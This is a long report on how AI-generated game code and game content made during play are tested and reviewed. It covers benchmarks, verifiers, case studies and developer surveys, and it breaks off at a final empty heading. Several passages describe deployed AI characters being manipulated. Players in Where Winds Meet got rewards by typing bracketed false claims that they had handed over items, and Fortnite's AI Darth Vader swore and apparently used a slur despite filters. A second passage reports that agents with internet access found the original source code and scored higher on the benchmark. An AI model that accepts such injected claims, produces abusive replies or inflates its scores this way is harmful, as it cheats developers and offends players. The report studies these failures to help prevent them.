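GameLogicBench tests the rules at every tick, which is one update of the game's simulation, because checking only the final state can miss errors. For example, a door that should open after the player collects three keys might open after the second. If the player then collects the third key, the final state is still correct, and only a check during play reveals the error.

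The hidden tests also vary the situation. In one task, a character must be able to climb low steps from any direction but not high ones. The agent can try a public example in which the character approaches a step from one side. The hidden tests include an approach from the other side, with a wall farther along that is too high to climb.

Che and colleagues tried weaker grading on 488 submissions, from 36 tasks, that had failed the full tests. When they checked only the final state, 13% passed, and when they kept the checks at every tick but ran only the public example, 86% passed. A developer who tries a new feature once, in the way the request describes, could easily miss the same faults.

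Most failures occurred late in the sequence of checks. In 74% of failed scenarios, the submitted code ran but broke a required rule. Agents passed 89% of scenarios about the engine's own clock and physics. Their pass rates were between 53% and 59% on scenarios about timing, movement through space, and decisions that a character has to stick to.

Results also varied between attempts. Over three attempts at each task, Qwen 3.8 Max solved 45% of the tasks on average, 63% at least once and 28% every time.

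Internet access can inflate such scores. Che and colleagues blocked it for their main results because many tasks came from public projects. When they allowed it for five combinations of model and agent program, four found the original source code and scored higher.

### Omitted requirements, logic errors and invented features

SWE-Game covers larger tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 50.4 points when it built a game from a short brief, 59.7 from a full design document and 54.1 when it completed an unfinished project. It scored higher when a working game already existed, with 72.4 for porting one from Godot to Unity and 83.5 for repairing faults.

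To grade games whose code differs, Chen and colleagues require each submission to label its important parts, such as the player, hazards and health. The grader can then move the player onto a spike and check that health falls or the player returns to a checkpoint. It also repeats runs without any input, and if a door opens when nobody has collected a key, the agent gets no credit for opening it.

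The results of the checks agree well with the judgments of human reviewers, who assessed 1,200 specific behaviours in 100 generated games. The checks caught 94% of the defects and wrongly rejected 9% of the correct behaviours. A model that judged videos of the same games caught 75% of the defects and wrongly rejected 19% of the correct behaviours.

The mechanics score needs more caution for games built from a brief. On these games, Opus 5 earned 81 points for playability but only 28 for mechanics. Playability depends largely on demonstrations that the agent recorded for its own game. For the mechanics score, the grader also replays input from the original game with the original timing. The brief leaves the layout and movement speed open, so a sound game with a slightly lower jump could fail the replay.

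Chen and colleagues sorted the problems in submissions from three models into seven categories. The three most relevant can be illustrated with a locked door that should open once the player has collected a set number of keys. If the agent builds the door without a lock, it has omitted a requirement. If the door opens after the wrong number of keys, the game logic is wrong. If the count is right but the key's signal never reaches the door, the fault is in engine integration.

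Omitted requirements were the most common type of problem for GPT-5.6 Luna (56% of its problems) and Opus 5 (37%). Logic errors were the most common for GLM 5.3 Flash (52%). These are shares of each model's own problems, so they don't show which model omitted the most requirements.

None of the seven categories is specifically for invented engine features. A call to a function the engine lacks would probably count as an engine-integration error. That category made up 17% of GPT-5.6 Luna's problems, but it also includes real features the agent connected wrongly. Agents can remove many invented calls before submitting their work, because the engine reports an error when it reaches one, and agents in GameLogicBench launched the engine in 99% of sessions. Invented functions are therefore probably a small part of the errors left in finished work, although nobody has counted them separately.

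### Testing one requirement at a time

Some requirements apply only late in a game, and a tester may need an hour of play to reach them. *GameGen-Verifier* (Jia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by setting the running game directly to the state to be tested. To check a boss fight, it creates the boss, puts the player in the arena and marks the earlier quests as complete.

A language model first turns the game's written specification into small tests, each with a starting state, a short series of actions and an expected result. It reads the source code to find the variables it has to set. For the door, one test could set the key count to two, place the player beside the last key, move the player onto it and check that the door opens. Another could start with one key and check that the door stays shut after the player collects a second. A model that can interpret images judges the result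 from screenshots and logs. Ordinary program checks help when the expected result is a value in the game.

Jia and colleagues tested GameGen-Verifier on 100 browser games that Claude Code had generated. Three people played each game and marked which parts of the specification it failed, with disagreements settled by majority vote. Using GPT-5.4, GameGen-Verifier matched the players on 92.2% of the judgements and took about seven minutes per game. An agent that played the games and had to work through a checklist matched them on 58.8% and took about two hours per game. Much of that gap comes from requirements that the playing agent never managed to test. When it did pass a requirement, the players agreed 97% of the time, compared with 91% for GameGen-Verifier.

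GameGen-Verifier's 92.2% agreement with the players is less impressive given how many requirements they passed. The published figures imply that this share was about 81%, so a verifier that always answered "pass" would have agreed with them equally often. The figures also imply that GameGen-Verifier never rejected a requirement that the players had passed, but passed roughly 40% of those they had rejected. Developers can therefore trust its failure reports much more than its passes.

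Setting the state directly also leaves untested whether a player can reach that state. If the third key is behind the door, both door tests pass even though no player can open the door, so a team would still need at least one complete playthrough. Jia and colleagues have not yet tried the method on Godot, Unity or Unreal games, where changing the state of a running game takes different tools.

### New features in an existing game

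*An Exploratory Case Study of LLM-Assisted Refactoring and Gameplay Feature Generation* (Wunderlich, Kleffmann and Lempert, 2026) shows how a feature can pass its tests but fail in play. The small study used GPT-4o, a much older model than those in the agent benchmarks, to change an endless runner written in Python. The player runs, jumps, slides and shoots while avoiding cars, meteors and robots. The whole codebase, about 32,000 tokens, fitted into the prompt.

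| Task | Rounds of prompting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganise the handling of game states | 3 | Worked |
| Remove repeated code for loading pictures | 7 | Worked |
| Unify the movement controls | 5 | Worked |
| Detect collisions by visible pixels | 4 | Worked |
| Add a power-up that shrinks the player | 8 | Failed in play |
| Let the player land on moving cars | 6 | Failed in play |

Both failed features passed their unit tests. The shrinking power-up changed the character's size but interfered with jumping, sliding and the weapon. The car feature handled landings incorrectly. Each new feature had to work with several older ones, and the tests did not cover all the combinations. GPT-4o had written each feature's tests before its code, so it may have missed the same interactions in both.

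Six tasks in one game are too few to establish a success rate, and the new features may have been harder than the reorganisations. Wunderlich and colleagues also warn against applying the results to newer models or to agents. Later results from GameLogicBench are still consistent with theirs, as all twelve models tested under Claude Code solved a smaller share of tasks in large existing projects than of tasks involving one isolated rule.

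### Fun, balance and maintenance

All these tests check whether a game meets a specification, which a dull game can do. If a developer asks for a door that needs thirty keys, the code can pass all five checks and the level can still be tedious. Che and colleagues left out mechanics whose correctness depends on how they look or feel, because they can't be checked with a fixed rule. Balance is difficult to test for the same reason. A test can confirm that a sword costs 50 coins, but the right price depends on how quickly players earn coins and what else they want to buy.

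SWE-Game comes closest to measuring players' impressions. A model scores how clear and attractive each game's presentation is, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with human ratings of 200 gameplay clips. People watching a clip can judge the art and on-screen feedback, but not whether they would want to keep playing.

SWE-Game's repair tasks provide a little more evidence about maintenance, because they test whether a fix leaves other behaviour intact. Opus 5 scored 90 out of 100 for fixing the faulty behaviour and 93 for preserving the rest, while Qwen 3.8 Flash scored 44 and 81. But the grading doesn't cover how readable the repaired code is, and nobody has to change it again.

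Wunderlich and colleagues measured the code itself. When GPT-4o removed the repeated code for loading pictures, the file became much shorter and its maintainability index rose, but two measures of complexity got worse. A direct test of maintainability would compare the progress other developers or agents make when extending the generated code months later with their progress on code that people wrote.

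## Case studies of content generated while a game runs

When a game generates content during play, an error that passes the automatic checks reaches the player directly. Every further check or retry makes the player wait longer. If the game's rules use the content, a mistake can make the player lose a fight or receive an unearned reward.

Delay alone rules out many methods that work during development. In *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games*, Mian, Bradbury and colleagues (2026) reviewed 42 papers on game characters driven by language models and found response times of 2.6 to 15 seconds. If a player will wait five seconds, even the fastest of these systems can't finish a second attempt. DiffCodeGen's method of choosing among 18 candidates after a minute of testing would take far too long.

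Three of the 42 papers avoid the delay by generating content in advance. In one system, BPST, a model writes each branch of dialogue in several emotional tones before launch, and a simple learning algorithm chooses among them during play. Characters built this way cannot respond to anything the writers did not foresee.

### Two student games at the University of Calgary

Johnson and colleagues studied two games that generate content from players' input. In *Wizdom Run*, the role-playing game from the first section, a model turns study notes into quiz questions. In *Sena*, players make decisions about sustainable software and see the consequences build up, while a model answers their questions and gives feedback. Seven students built the games in a course and a research project, both of which required them to include a language model. One game took three months to build and the other took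 six.

The study used collaborative autoethnography, in which people analyse their own experience as data. The researchers collected five written reflections of about two pages each and consulted the design documents and code for context. The instructor did most of the analysis, and five of the seven students co-wrote the paper.

One student recalled a simple mathematics question with no correct option. Another said some medium and hard questions felt easy. The correct answer was also repeatedly in the same slot, which players could exploit. If it were in slot B 60% of the time, a player who always chose B would score 60% without reading the questions, compared with 25% from random guessing.

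These faults affect combat because players can't get the mana they need for spells when a question has no correct option, however well they know the subject. One student worried that players would stop learning and just try "to figure out how the AI thinks".

The students' main fix was to specify the exact format of the model's answers so that the rest of the program could read them. They also had to keep adjusting the difficulty levels. Johnson and colleagues conclude that such games need schemas and validation. However, they give no error counts from before and after the changes, so the study doesn't show how much these measures help.

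It also can't show how often the faults occur or whether players mind them. Nobody outside the teams tested the games for the study, and the students were describing their own work from memory. But a single unanswerable question proves that this kind of failure happens, and people who know the code can explain how it affects the rest of the game. According to one reflection, the same document generally produced the same kinds of questions, so much of the variety between campaigns came from the players' notes.

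### One quiz question from prompt to play

An invented example shows where a game could catch the unanswerable question. Suppose a player has imported notes on percentages.

1. Prompt: the game sends the model a passage from the notes and asks for one question of medium difficulty.
2. Schema: the answer must contain the question, four numbers as options, the position of the correct option, a difficulty level, and the calculation in a form that a program can evaluate. The model asks "What is 15% of 80?", offers 8, 10, 15 and 20, marks 15 as correct, and gives the calculation as 0.15 × 80. Every field has the right type, so the format is valid.
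3. Validation: a program evaluates the calculation, gets 12, finds that 12 is not among the options and rejects the question.
4. Retry: the game asks again. This time the options are 8, 12, 15 and 20, and the model marks 12, so the question passes.
5. Fallback: if no question had passed before the deadline, the game would have used a stored one that a person had already approved.
6. Play: the game shuffles the options itself, which removes any pattern in the position of the correct answer. It then shows the question and saves it with the player's response.

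The schema can't replace the validator because it checks only the form of the answer. It therefore also accepts "hard" as the difficulty of any question, even an easy one.

The validator can also miss errors. If the question asked for 15% of 60 but the calculation still read 0.15 × 80, the validator would approve the wrong answer. The game could prevent this mismatch by building the question's wording from the calculation, which would leave the model fewer chances to make a mistake.

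A validator can't check answers to history questions by calculation, but it could require the model to copy the sentence from the notes that supports its answer, then check that the sentence appears in the notes and contains the option marked correct. This would catch many invented facts, but not questions with two defensible answers or mistakes in the notes. *Wizdom Run* stores its questions in a database, so a game with that design could run slower checks after importing the notes and before the first fight.

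### What to do after a rejection

Developers disagree about whether to tell the model what was wrong when they retry. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), a test of nine models, sends validation errors back to the model and allows up to three retries. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports better results from retrying without showing the model the error. Its researchers enforced the output format in a set of interactive tasks, but models still sometimes made invalid moves, such as requesting a part of a tree they could not yet reach. When the researchers showed them the error, the models often repeated the move.

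Temperature may explain part of the difference. The retry program in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* has a default temperature of zero, so it usually has to change the prompt to get a different answer, which it does by adding the error message. A silent retry relies on sampling to vary the answer. It can still work on the newer Claude and Gemini models that no longer let developers set the temperature, because their answers vary by default.

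Neither kind of retry helps much if the model can't do the task. In *Less Is More*, Oliveira (2026) describes five days of work on *Palabrita*, a word-guessing game for Android phones that runs small models on the phone. At first, the model had to produce a whole puzzle, including the word, category, difficulty and five hints. It wrapped its answers in stray formatting, translated the field names, and chose words with the wrong number of letters. Oliveira rewrote the prompts four times and added retries that reported the failure.

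The lasting solution was to give the model less to do. In the final version, the word comes from a curated list and the model writes only three short hints. If the model fails, a fixed procedure supplies a substitute without using it. A bad hint may annoy the player, but the puzzle still has a valid answer. This is one developer's account of one game, without a controlled comparison of the remedies. The smaller of the two models has only about 600 million parameters, and Oliveira notes that large cloud models almost always produce output in a valid format.

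### A small model that retries until it succeeds

A studio can also train a small model for one narrow task. *High-quality generation of dynamic game content via small language models* (Munk, Valdivia and Burelli, 2026) presents DefameLM, a model that writes posters for smear campaigns in a medieval role-playing game. The game gives the model one or two embarrassing facts about the target, an audience such as soldiers, and a comic angle such as bad family lineage. Ordinary code updates the characters' reputations, so the generated text does not affect who wins.

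To make the training data, the researchers combined choices from lists of countries, professions, factions and other details. Earlier choices could limit later ones, which kept the combinations consistent with the game world. GPT-4o mini filled in the descriptions and GPT-4o wrote the posters. This produced 1,800 pairs of inputs and posters. The researchers used 1,440 of them to train the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and the other 360 to test it.

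GPT-4o also graded the results against seven pass-or-fail criteria, including whether the poster used all the facts coherently, conveyed the comic angle and stayed within the medieval setting. A result that failed any one criterion failed overall. The researchers compared versions of the model that stored each weight in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes a model smaller and faster but can reduce its quality.

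The researchers used a temperature of 0.75, which they chose after informal trials, so that a retry could give a different result. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the average number of attempts is 1/p, and

expected time = loading time + (1/p) × time per attempt

They estimated p for each of 50 inputs by generating 100 posters per input, and measured the times on a gaming PC. Munk then scored posters for 100 inputs by hand. The last two columns of the table use the strictest version of those scores, which required full marks on every criterion.

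| Version | Passed by GPT-4o | Median expected time | Slowest input | Passed by Munk, strict standard | Expected time, strict standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 78% | 2.1 s | 5.1 s | 20% | 4.5 s |
| 8-bit | 94% | 2.5 s | 6.1 s | 45% | 3.6 s |
| 16-bit | 93% | 4.8 s | 15 s | 35% | 9.7 s |

The 4-bit version fails most often but can make four attempts in the time the 16-bit version takes to make one. That makes it the quickest way to get an acceptable poster by GPT-4o's standard. However, it needs five attempts on average to meet the strict standard, so the 8-bit version is quicker there.

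The researchers aimed for a wait of no more than five seconds, which a short cutscene could hide. Even when the average wait is below that limit, many waits are longer. By the strict standard, the 8-bit version can make three attempts in five seconds, and at least one succeeds 1 − 0.55³ = 83% of the time. The 4-bit version can make five, and at least one succeeds 67% of the time. A game would therefore need a stored poster for between a sixth and a third of requests, and more often for difficult inputs.

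These times also leave out the judging. In the experiment, GPT-4o judged the posters over the internet, which an offline game can't do, and Munk and colleagues have not yet built a local replacement. The choice of judge matters a great deal, since GPT-4o mini passed nearly all the posters while Claude Haiku 4.5 passed only 20% overall. DefameLM is good evidence that a small model can often write a usable poster within a few seconds, but without a local judge, the game has no way to check whether a poster is usable or whether to retry.

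### Darth Vader in *Fortnite*

DefameLM accepts only structured choices from players, but a conversational character has to respond to anything they say. In May 2025, Epic Games added Darth Vader to its online shooter *Fortnite* as a companion who could talk with players. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his replies, and software converted them to speech in the voice of the late actor James Earl Jones.

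Epic had written instructions and filters to block harmful replies, but on the first day Vader swore back at a player who had sworn at him, according to Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*. In another clip, he appeared to use an anti-gay slur. Epic said he was responding to a prompt about "carcinogens". The company changed the system after each incident. In a statement quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*, it said it fixed the swearing less than 30 minutes after it happened. Its statements that day did not explain what the fixes changed.

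Epic had other safeguards that did not depend on blocking every bad reply. Children could talk to Vader only if a parent turned the feature on, and he would leave the squad of a player who kept trying to make him break the rules. Players could also report him, according to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader*.

Swearing breaks the developer's rules without contradicting any fact, so it isn't a hallucination. It is also harder to test for than a call to a missing method. Testers can try a few thousand prompts, but a popular game has far more players, and some deliberately look for failures. If one reply in 100,000 were offensive, testers who read 5,000 replies would have about a 5% chance of seeing one, while ten million replies to players would contain about 100 offensive ones.

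Epic has since opened the technology to people who build their own games, known as islands, inside *Fortnite*. Creators have been able to publish islands with such characters since 30 July 2026, as Epic announced in *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026). They can test a character in an editor before players meet it. Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* gives the example of a restaurant cashier who talks about perfecting a craft in the kitchen. The creator corrects this by adding to the prompt that the cashier works only at the register and that someone else does the cooking. After release, players can report what a character says under a separate category, "Conversational AI", so they now do part of the checking.

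### Dialogue that decides outcomes

Some games let a conversation determine what a player receives. In *Where Winds Meet*, an open-world game by Everstone Studio, characters driven by a chatbot set players tasks, then become friendly and send gifts when they are satisfied. PCGamesN reported in November 2025 that players were getting these rewards without doing the tasks. One trick was to repeat the character's last words as a question until the character expressed gratitude. The characters also describe their actions in brackets, so a player could type in brackets that they had handed over an item, and the character would accept this as true.

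The second trick works because the model uses only the conversation to judge whether the task is complete. If a character asks for a treasure chest, the game can check the player's inventory for it before granting the reward, and use the model only to write the character's thanks.

Persuasion is harder to verify because there is no inventory to check. Epic's *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) describes a character who guards the entrance to a tournament. The player may have to reach a certain level and also convince the guard that they are worthy. The model reports its verdict in a structured field, and the game opens the gates if the player succeeds. Ordinary code can check the level and keep out players who haven't reached it, but the model's verdict alone decides whether the others get in.

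Such a verdict can vary from one attempt to the next, so retrying raises the player's chance of success, as measured by pass@k. If a weak argument has a 10% chance of convincing the guard and each attempt is independent, a player who tries ten times gets in 65% of the time. Getting in then depends more on patience than on persuasion, unless the game limits attempts or the guard remembers earlier ones. In a competitive game, two players could also make the same argument and get different results.

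Another approach is to let the model create things but restrict what they can do. *Real-Time World Crafting* (2025) presents *Latent Space*, a team battle game in which players describe spells in their own words, such as "Singeing arrow volley". The model translates the description into a restricted data format, and the game builds the spell from that. Because the model never writes general-purpose code, it can't call a function that the engine lacks. If the format allowed any number as damage, a valid spell could still end the battle in one turn, so the game would also need limits on the values.

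### How players react

In *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2026) analysed 508,192 English-language Steam reviews. They compared games whose developers had disclosed using generative AI with games that players had tagged for procedural generation, an older technique in which designers write algorithms that build levels or worlds. Reviewers recommended the AI games 68.4% of the time and the procedural ones 86.3%.

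The gap was 21 percentage points for full releases but only 8 for early-access games, which developers sell before finishing them. It was 27.5 points for action games and less than 2 for simulations. AI games still had lower odds of a recommendation (odds ratio 0.63) after the researchers accounted for price, early access and time played. The comparison can't isolate the effect of AI, because the two groups also differ in ways such as budget and the developers' experience.

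The study provides little evidence about run-time generation because Steam's AI label covers artwork, voices and translations made during development as well as content generated during play, and the researchers did not separate the two. Most of the complaints they describe concern finished assets, such as hands with extra fingers, robotic voices and translations that nobody had proofread. Reviewers often took these faults as a sign that the developer didn't care. Some praised a game but didn't recommend it because they objected to AI replacing artists.

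The reviews most relevant to run-time generation are among the 600 that the researchers selected for closer reading. Some reviewers welcomed AI when it was part of the game itself. One loved talking with characters, and another enjoyed an arrogant king who mocks players whose stories don't interest him. These examples show that some players like such games, but not how many, because the researchers included only reviews that mentioned AI and deliberately made 70% of the sample negative.

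Knowing or suspecting that AI made something can lower players' opinion of it. In an earlier experiment that Bazzaz and Cooper describe, people played short *Super Mario Bros.* and *Sokoban* levels. They could barely tell which levels AI had generated, but they rated levels as less fun and more frustrating when they believed AI had made them. A validator that removes faulty questions does not prevent this dislike.

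## Surveys and interviews on how developers review and select output

During development, developers can reject, choose and edit output before it reaches players. Most of what researchers know about this process comes from surveys and interviews. These show which checks developers value and what they find difficult, but developers forget steps and may describe themselves as more careful than they are. A few studies also recorded what developers did.

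### Game developers treat output as a draft

*Generative AI in Game Development* (Ternar, Denisova and colleagues, 2025) combines ten qualitative studies of people who make games with generative AI. The smallest followed two academics through ten days of development, and the largest analysed 3,091 online posts by independent developers. Ternar and colleagues rated four of the studies as high quality, three as medium and three as low. They left out content generated during play.

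Across the studies, developers treat output as provisional because it rarely fits the project unchanged. An image may clash with the game's style or lack the transparent background it needs. Code may fail inside the engine, and developers have to look for the cause there because talking to the model often isn't enough to find it. Students described hallucination as a routine risk. Participants in a game jam (a short game-making event) found that the model's comments and explanations often didn't help much when they handed code over to someone else.

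Developers correct code mainly by prompting again. They run a script, copy the error message into the next prompt, and repeat until it works. With images, a single attempt seldom gives an acceptable result, so they more often generate several and choose one, which they then edit. Unedited 3D models were rarely usable, although few of the studies covered them. Editing takes time, though it isn't always a sign that the tool has failed. In one set of classroom exercises with tight specifications, changing the work by hand was faster than using the AI model.

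Some developers also reported that a higher temperature gave them more varied text, along with nonsense that someone had to find and remove. This matches the controlled experiments, in which variety helped only people who could filter out the bad candidates.

The studies date from 2023 to 2025, so their findings about what models can do are out of date. Ternar and colleagues found no evidence of output that was ready to use without revision, and in the game jam it was hard to get a complete game from one prompt. Claude Fable 5.2 has since generated the first version of *Saltline* from one prompt. Developers probably have fewer broken scripts to repair now, but designers still have to read every candidate line of dialogue to choose the best one.

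### How many game developers use generative AI

GDC (2026), which organises the Game Developers Conference, surveyed more than 2,300 people in the games industry for its *2026 State of the Game Industry*. The most common jobs among respondents were game design and narrative (22%), programming (17%), and visual and technical arts (16%). According to TechSpot (2026), 36% of respondents use generative AI at work. The share was 30% at game studios and 58% at publishers, support companies and marketing firms.

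The software vendor Ziva lists the report's figures for how people use AI: 81% for research and brainstorming, 47% for code, 47% for daily tasks such as email, and 35% for prototyping. These must be shares of the respondents who use AI, since only 36% of all respondents do. If so, only about one respondent in six uses it for code.

Developers' use of generative AI may no longer be growing. Outlook Respawn's *AI in video games* describes another survey, in which the share of developers using it rose by 12 percentage points from 24% and then fell by seven, which implies about 29%. In the GDC survey, 52% thought generative AI was harming the industry, up from 18% two years earlier. Some respondents may therefore be reluctant to admit using it.

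Adoption figures don't show how people check the results. The detailed evidence on that comes from surveys of software developers in general.

### What software developers say they check

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They kept 124 of the 492 submissions they received through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and 79 of the 91 they received through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research.

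The survey was designed to take 20 to 30 minutes, and most of the discarded submissions came from people or programs that finished it in less than 13. One rejected answer began, "A strong survey response would be:". About 64% of the remaining respondents lived in the United States. The sample shows a range of habits among current users but does not represent all developers.

| How respondents review agents' code | Share |
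|---|---|
| Compare it with the requirements | 63% |
| Inspect the changes | 56% |
| Try to understand the approach behind them | 53% |
| Rely on automated tests | 38% |
| Ask another developer | 21% |
| Use another AI tool | 12% |

Respondents could choose several answers. Most of the common checks require a person to read or think, yet 69% of the 202 who answered agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents. About half found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

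Agents also run commands, install packages and read files while they work, and many ask for permission first. Wu and colleagues asked about seven kinds of action, and 64% of respondents often approved at least one kind without looking closely. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, so care with code did not reliably extend to actions. In a game project, a command could delete artwork that nobody had backed up, and reviewing the finished script would not reveal the loss.

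Of the respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

People who program but are not professional software developers rely even more on informal checks. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 accounts from scientists and other researchers, nearly all in the United States. Each account described one recent task and how the researcher had judged the result. About 53% mentioned running the code and 19% reading it, while only 3% mentioned a test suite and 2% a review by someone else.

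Some respondents may have run tests without mentioning them. But 29% said elsewhere in the survey that they regularly used unit tests, which suggests that many did not use them for this task. Respondents' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they reported, but was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and themselves. A colleague's assurance that generated code is fine is therefore weak evidence that anyone has tested it.

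### Reviewing changes that AI has written

On most teams, someone other than the author reviews a pull request before it becomes part of the program. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 reviewers in 31 countries matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests.

| Reviewers' answers | Written by people | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 53% | 16% |
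| Would most often approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41% | 24% |
| Would most often approve once they can reason through the critical cases | 29% | 55% |
| Run or inspect tests to verify complicated logic | 52% | 65% |
| Would block approval while part of the change remains uncertain | 19% | 44% |

The reviewers ran or inspected tests more often for AI-written code, but fewer regarded tests as enough. They may have distrusted the tests as well as the code. Some complained of superficial tests and overconfident explanations. Of the 158 who found AI-written requests harder to approve, 41% cited missing knowledge of the project, such as an unwritten rule. About 30% said no responsible person could explain or defend the code.

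*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a similar reluctance. Reviewers were less willing to accept a change without further explanation if AI had written it, even when the change had passed its automated checks. This held for all eight types of change in the survey. The gap was largest for reorganising code without changing what it does, perhaps because there is no new behaviour to try out. The true effect of authorship may be smaller than reported, because the question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently.

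Both surveys measure what reviewers believe they would do. Rahman and colleagues collected nearly 3,900 public email addresses and advertised on LinkedIn but received only 261 replies, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

### What people do when researchers observe them

Reviewers' behaviour can differ from their stated distrust. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Some saw it labelled as written by a person and others as written by AI, but the label had no detectable effect on their decisions. A single revision is simpler to review than a whole pull request, and people can trust code less but still accept it. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that distrust of AI makes reviewers catch more errors.

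Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, recorded the screens of 76 people, mostly from university courses, during a 25-minute programming task. One group wrote Python to manage projects on GitHub, and the other connected a Java program to a database. Participants then divided their recordings into intervals and labelled what they had been doing in each. The share of intervals labelled as running code was about 10 percentage points higher among the 62 who used AI than among the others, and the share labelled as reading was about 15 points lower.

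Of the AI users, 32 finished every step, but only 10 of them got every step right, even though they could run their code and see the results. None of the 14 people without AI finished. The researchers had put people with little experience of AI programming in that group, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. The time limit also probably discouraged reading the code. Still, the recordings fit the accounts from research programmers, who also ran code much more often than they read it.

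Public records cover many more reviews but are harder to interpret. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined the history of pull requests on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones.

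The apparent growth in care depends partly on who counts as an independent reviewer. For 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable share for human-written pull requests was about 22%. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. A study that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time, so researchers disagree on whether oversight is improving.

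### Practices with some measured support

Teams recommend several ways to make review more reliable. To illustrate them, suppose an agent has to add the three-key door from the section on game engines, and the game must also remember whether the door is open.

The team can ask for small, separate changes, starting with the key counter, then the door, then the code that saves the door's state. Each change has to compile and pass its tests without the later ones, so a reviewer can accept the counter and send back the door. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. This supports keeping each change simple, although a short change can still be complex.

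In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) developed a fuller version of this practice with 17 practitioners. The reviewer starts with an overview of the whole change, then looks at its files, each of which has a risk rating. Files that have rarely changed in the project's history count as riskier. Finally, the reviewer goes through the change in chunks, which are the smallest sets of edits that compile and pass the tests together.

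A follow-up survey asked people about a prototype. The researchers discarded 54 of the 97 responses because a language model appeared to have written them. The remaining 43 respondents rated the chunks highest, at 3.9 out of 5, and 63% expected the tool to reduce their effort. They had watched an animated demonstration but had not used the tool, so the survey did not test that expectation. About a third had also taken part in the earlier workshops.

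Teams can also use tests that are not based on the model's own code. For example, before the agent starts, a developer can write tests that check that the door stays shut with two keys and opens with three, and block the agent from editing them. The evidence for this comes from the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues described earlier, in which tests written from the task description alone caught more faults than tests written after the faulty code. A model wrote both sets of tests. A developer who knows the game might write better ones, but the experiment did not test that.

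The evidence on recording where code came from is mixed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends showing the code's origin during review, for example in a pull request label or commit message. In a laboratory study of 28 people, participants often failed to recognise machine-generated code without help. Those who knew its origin put more effort into some checks and performed better. Singh and colleagues' larger experiment found no effect of a label on acceptance, so labels may help people repairing code more than those only approving it.

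A label on a whole request also doesn't show which parts a person wrote or later changed. If nearly every request has the label, reviewers may stop noticing it.

A fuller record includes the prompt, the model version and the effort setting. If the door code loses saved progress, the team can then search for other code that the same model wrote from a similar prompt. The benefit of doing this has been argued for but not measured, and few people seem ready to do it. Only 20% of the agent users surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues logged or audited what their agents did.

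### Practices that rest on reports

Comparing output with requirements was the most common check in that survey, and it works best when someone has written the requirements beforehand. For the door, the acceptance criteria might add that the key count resets when the level restarts and that the player can walk through the open doorway. For dialogue, they might require that a line fits the text box, mentions only places on the map and reveals nothing about the ending. A writer choosing among ten lines can then discard the unusable ones before judging style.

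Ternar and colleagues describe studios that set acceptance thresholds for each type of asset and repeat the same checks when the model changes. They do not report how many errors this prevents. Such checks are clearly needed, however, since 65% of agent users said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction.

Teams can also match the amount of review to the harm that an error could do. For the door, they might divide the work like this:

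| Change | Worst likely result | Review |
|---|---|---|
| A glow around the door | It looks wrong | Automatic checks, then a look at the door in the game |
| The number of keys needed | The player gets stuck | Independent tests, and a developer reads the change |
| Saving the door's state | Players lose their progress | A developer who knows the save system reads every line and tries old saved games |

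Individual developers do not seem to reliably review risky changes more strictly on their own. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked how much independence developers gave their agents, differences between developers explained 28% of the variation and differences between kinds of work only 2%. Respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than others did, for six of the seven kinds of action. A team that wants stricter review for risky changes therefore probably has to agree on the rules in advance.

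Agarwal and colleagues predict, based on practitioners' accounts, that such rules shorten the wait for routine changes and that requiring a person to approve every change lengthens it. Nobody has yet tested whether the faults that get through are as harmless as the team expected.

The last practice is to release a change in stages and keep a way to undo it. A studio might give the new door to its testers, then to 1% of players, and watch for crashes and for players who never leave the room. If a fault appears in one session out of 1,000, testers have only an 18% chance of seeing it in 200 sessions. The chance of it appearing in the first 5,000 player sessions is over 99%, and it would affect about five of them, compared with about 1,000 if the change reached a million sessions.

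Rolling back to the previous version restores the old code but not necessarily the players' progress. If the new version has already damaged saved games, the studio needs copies of them from before the release. The studio also has to notice the fault, which may not cause a crash. For example, a door might open one key too early.

Some developers want this kind of protection. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more independence, 19% of 175 answers mentioned limiting or undoing mistakes, and 35% mentioned seeing more of what agents do and why. Epic's quick changes to Darth Vader in *Fortnite* are an example of limiting mistakes. None of these accounts compares the harm with and without staged release.

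### Whether to read every line

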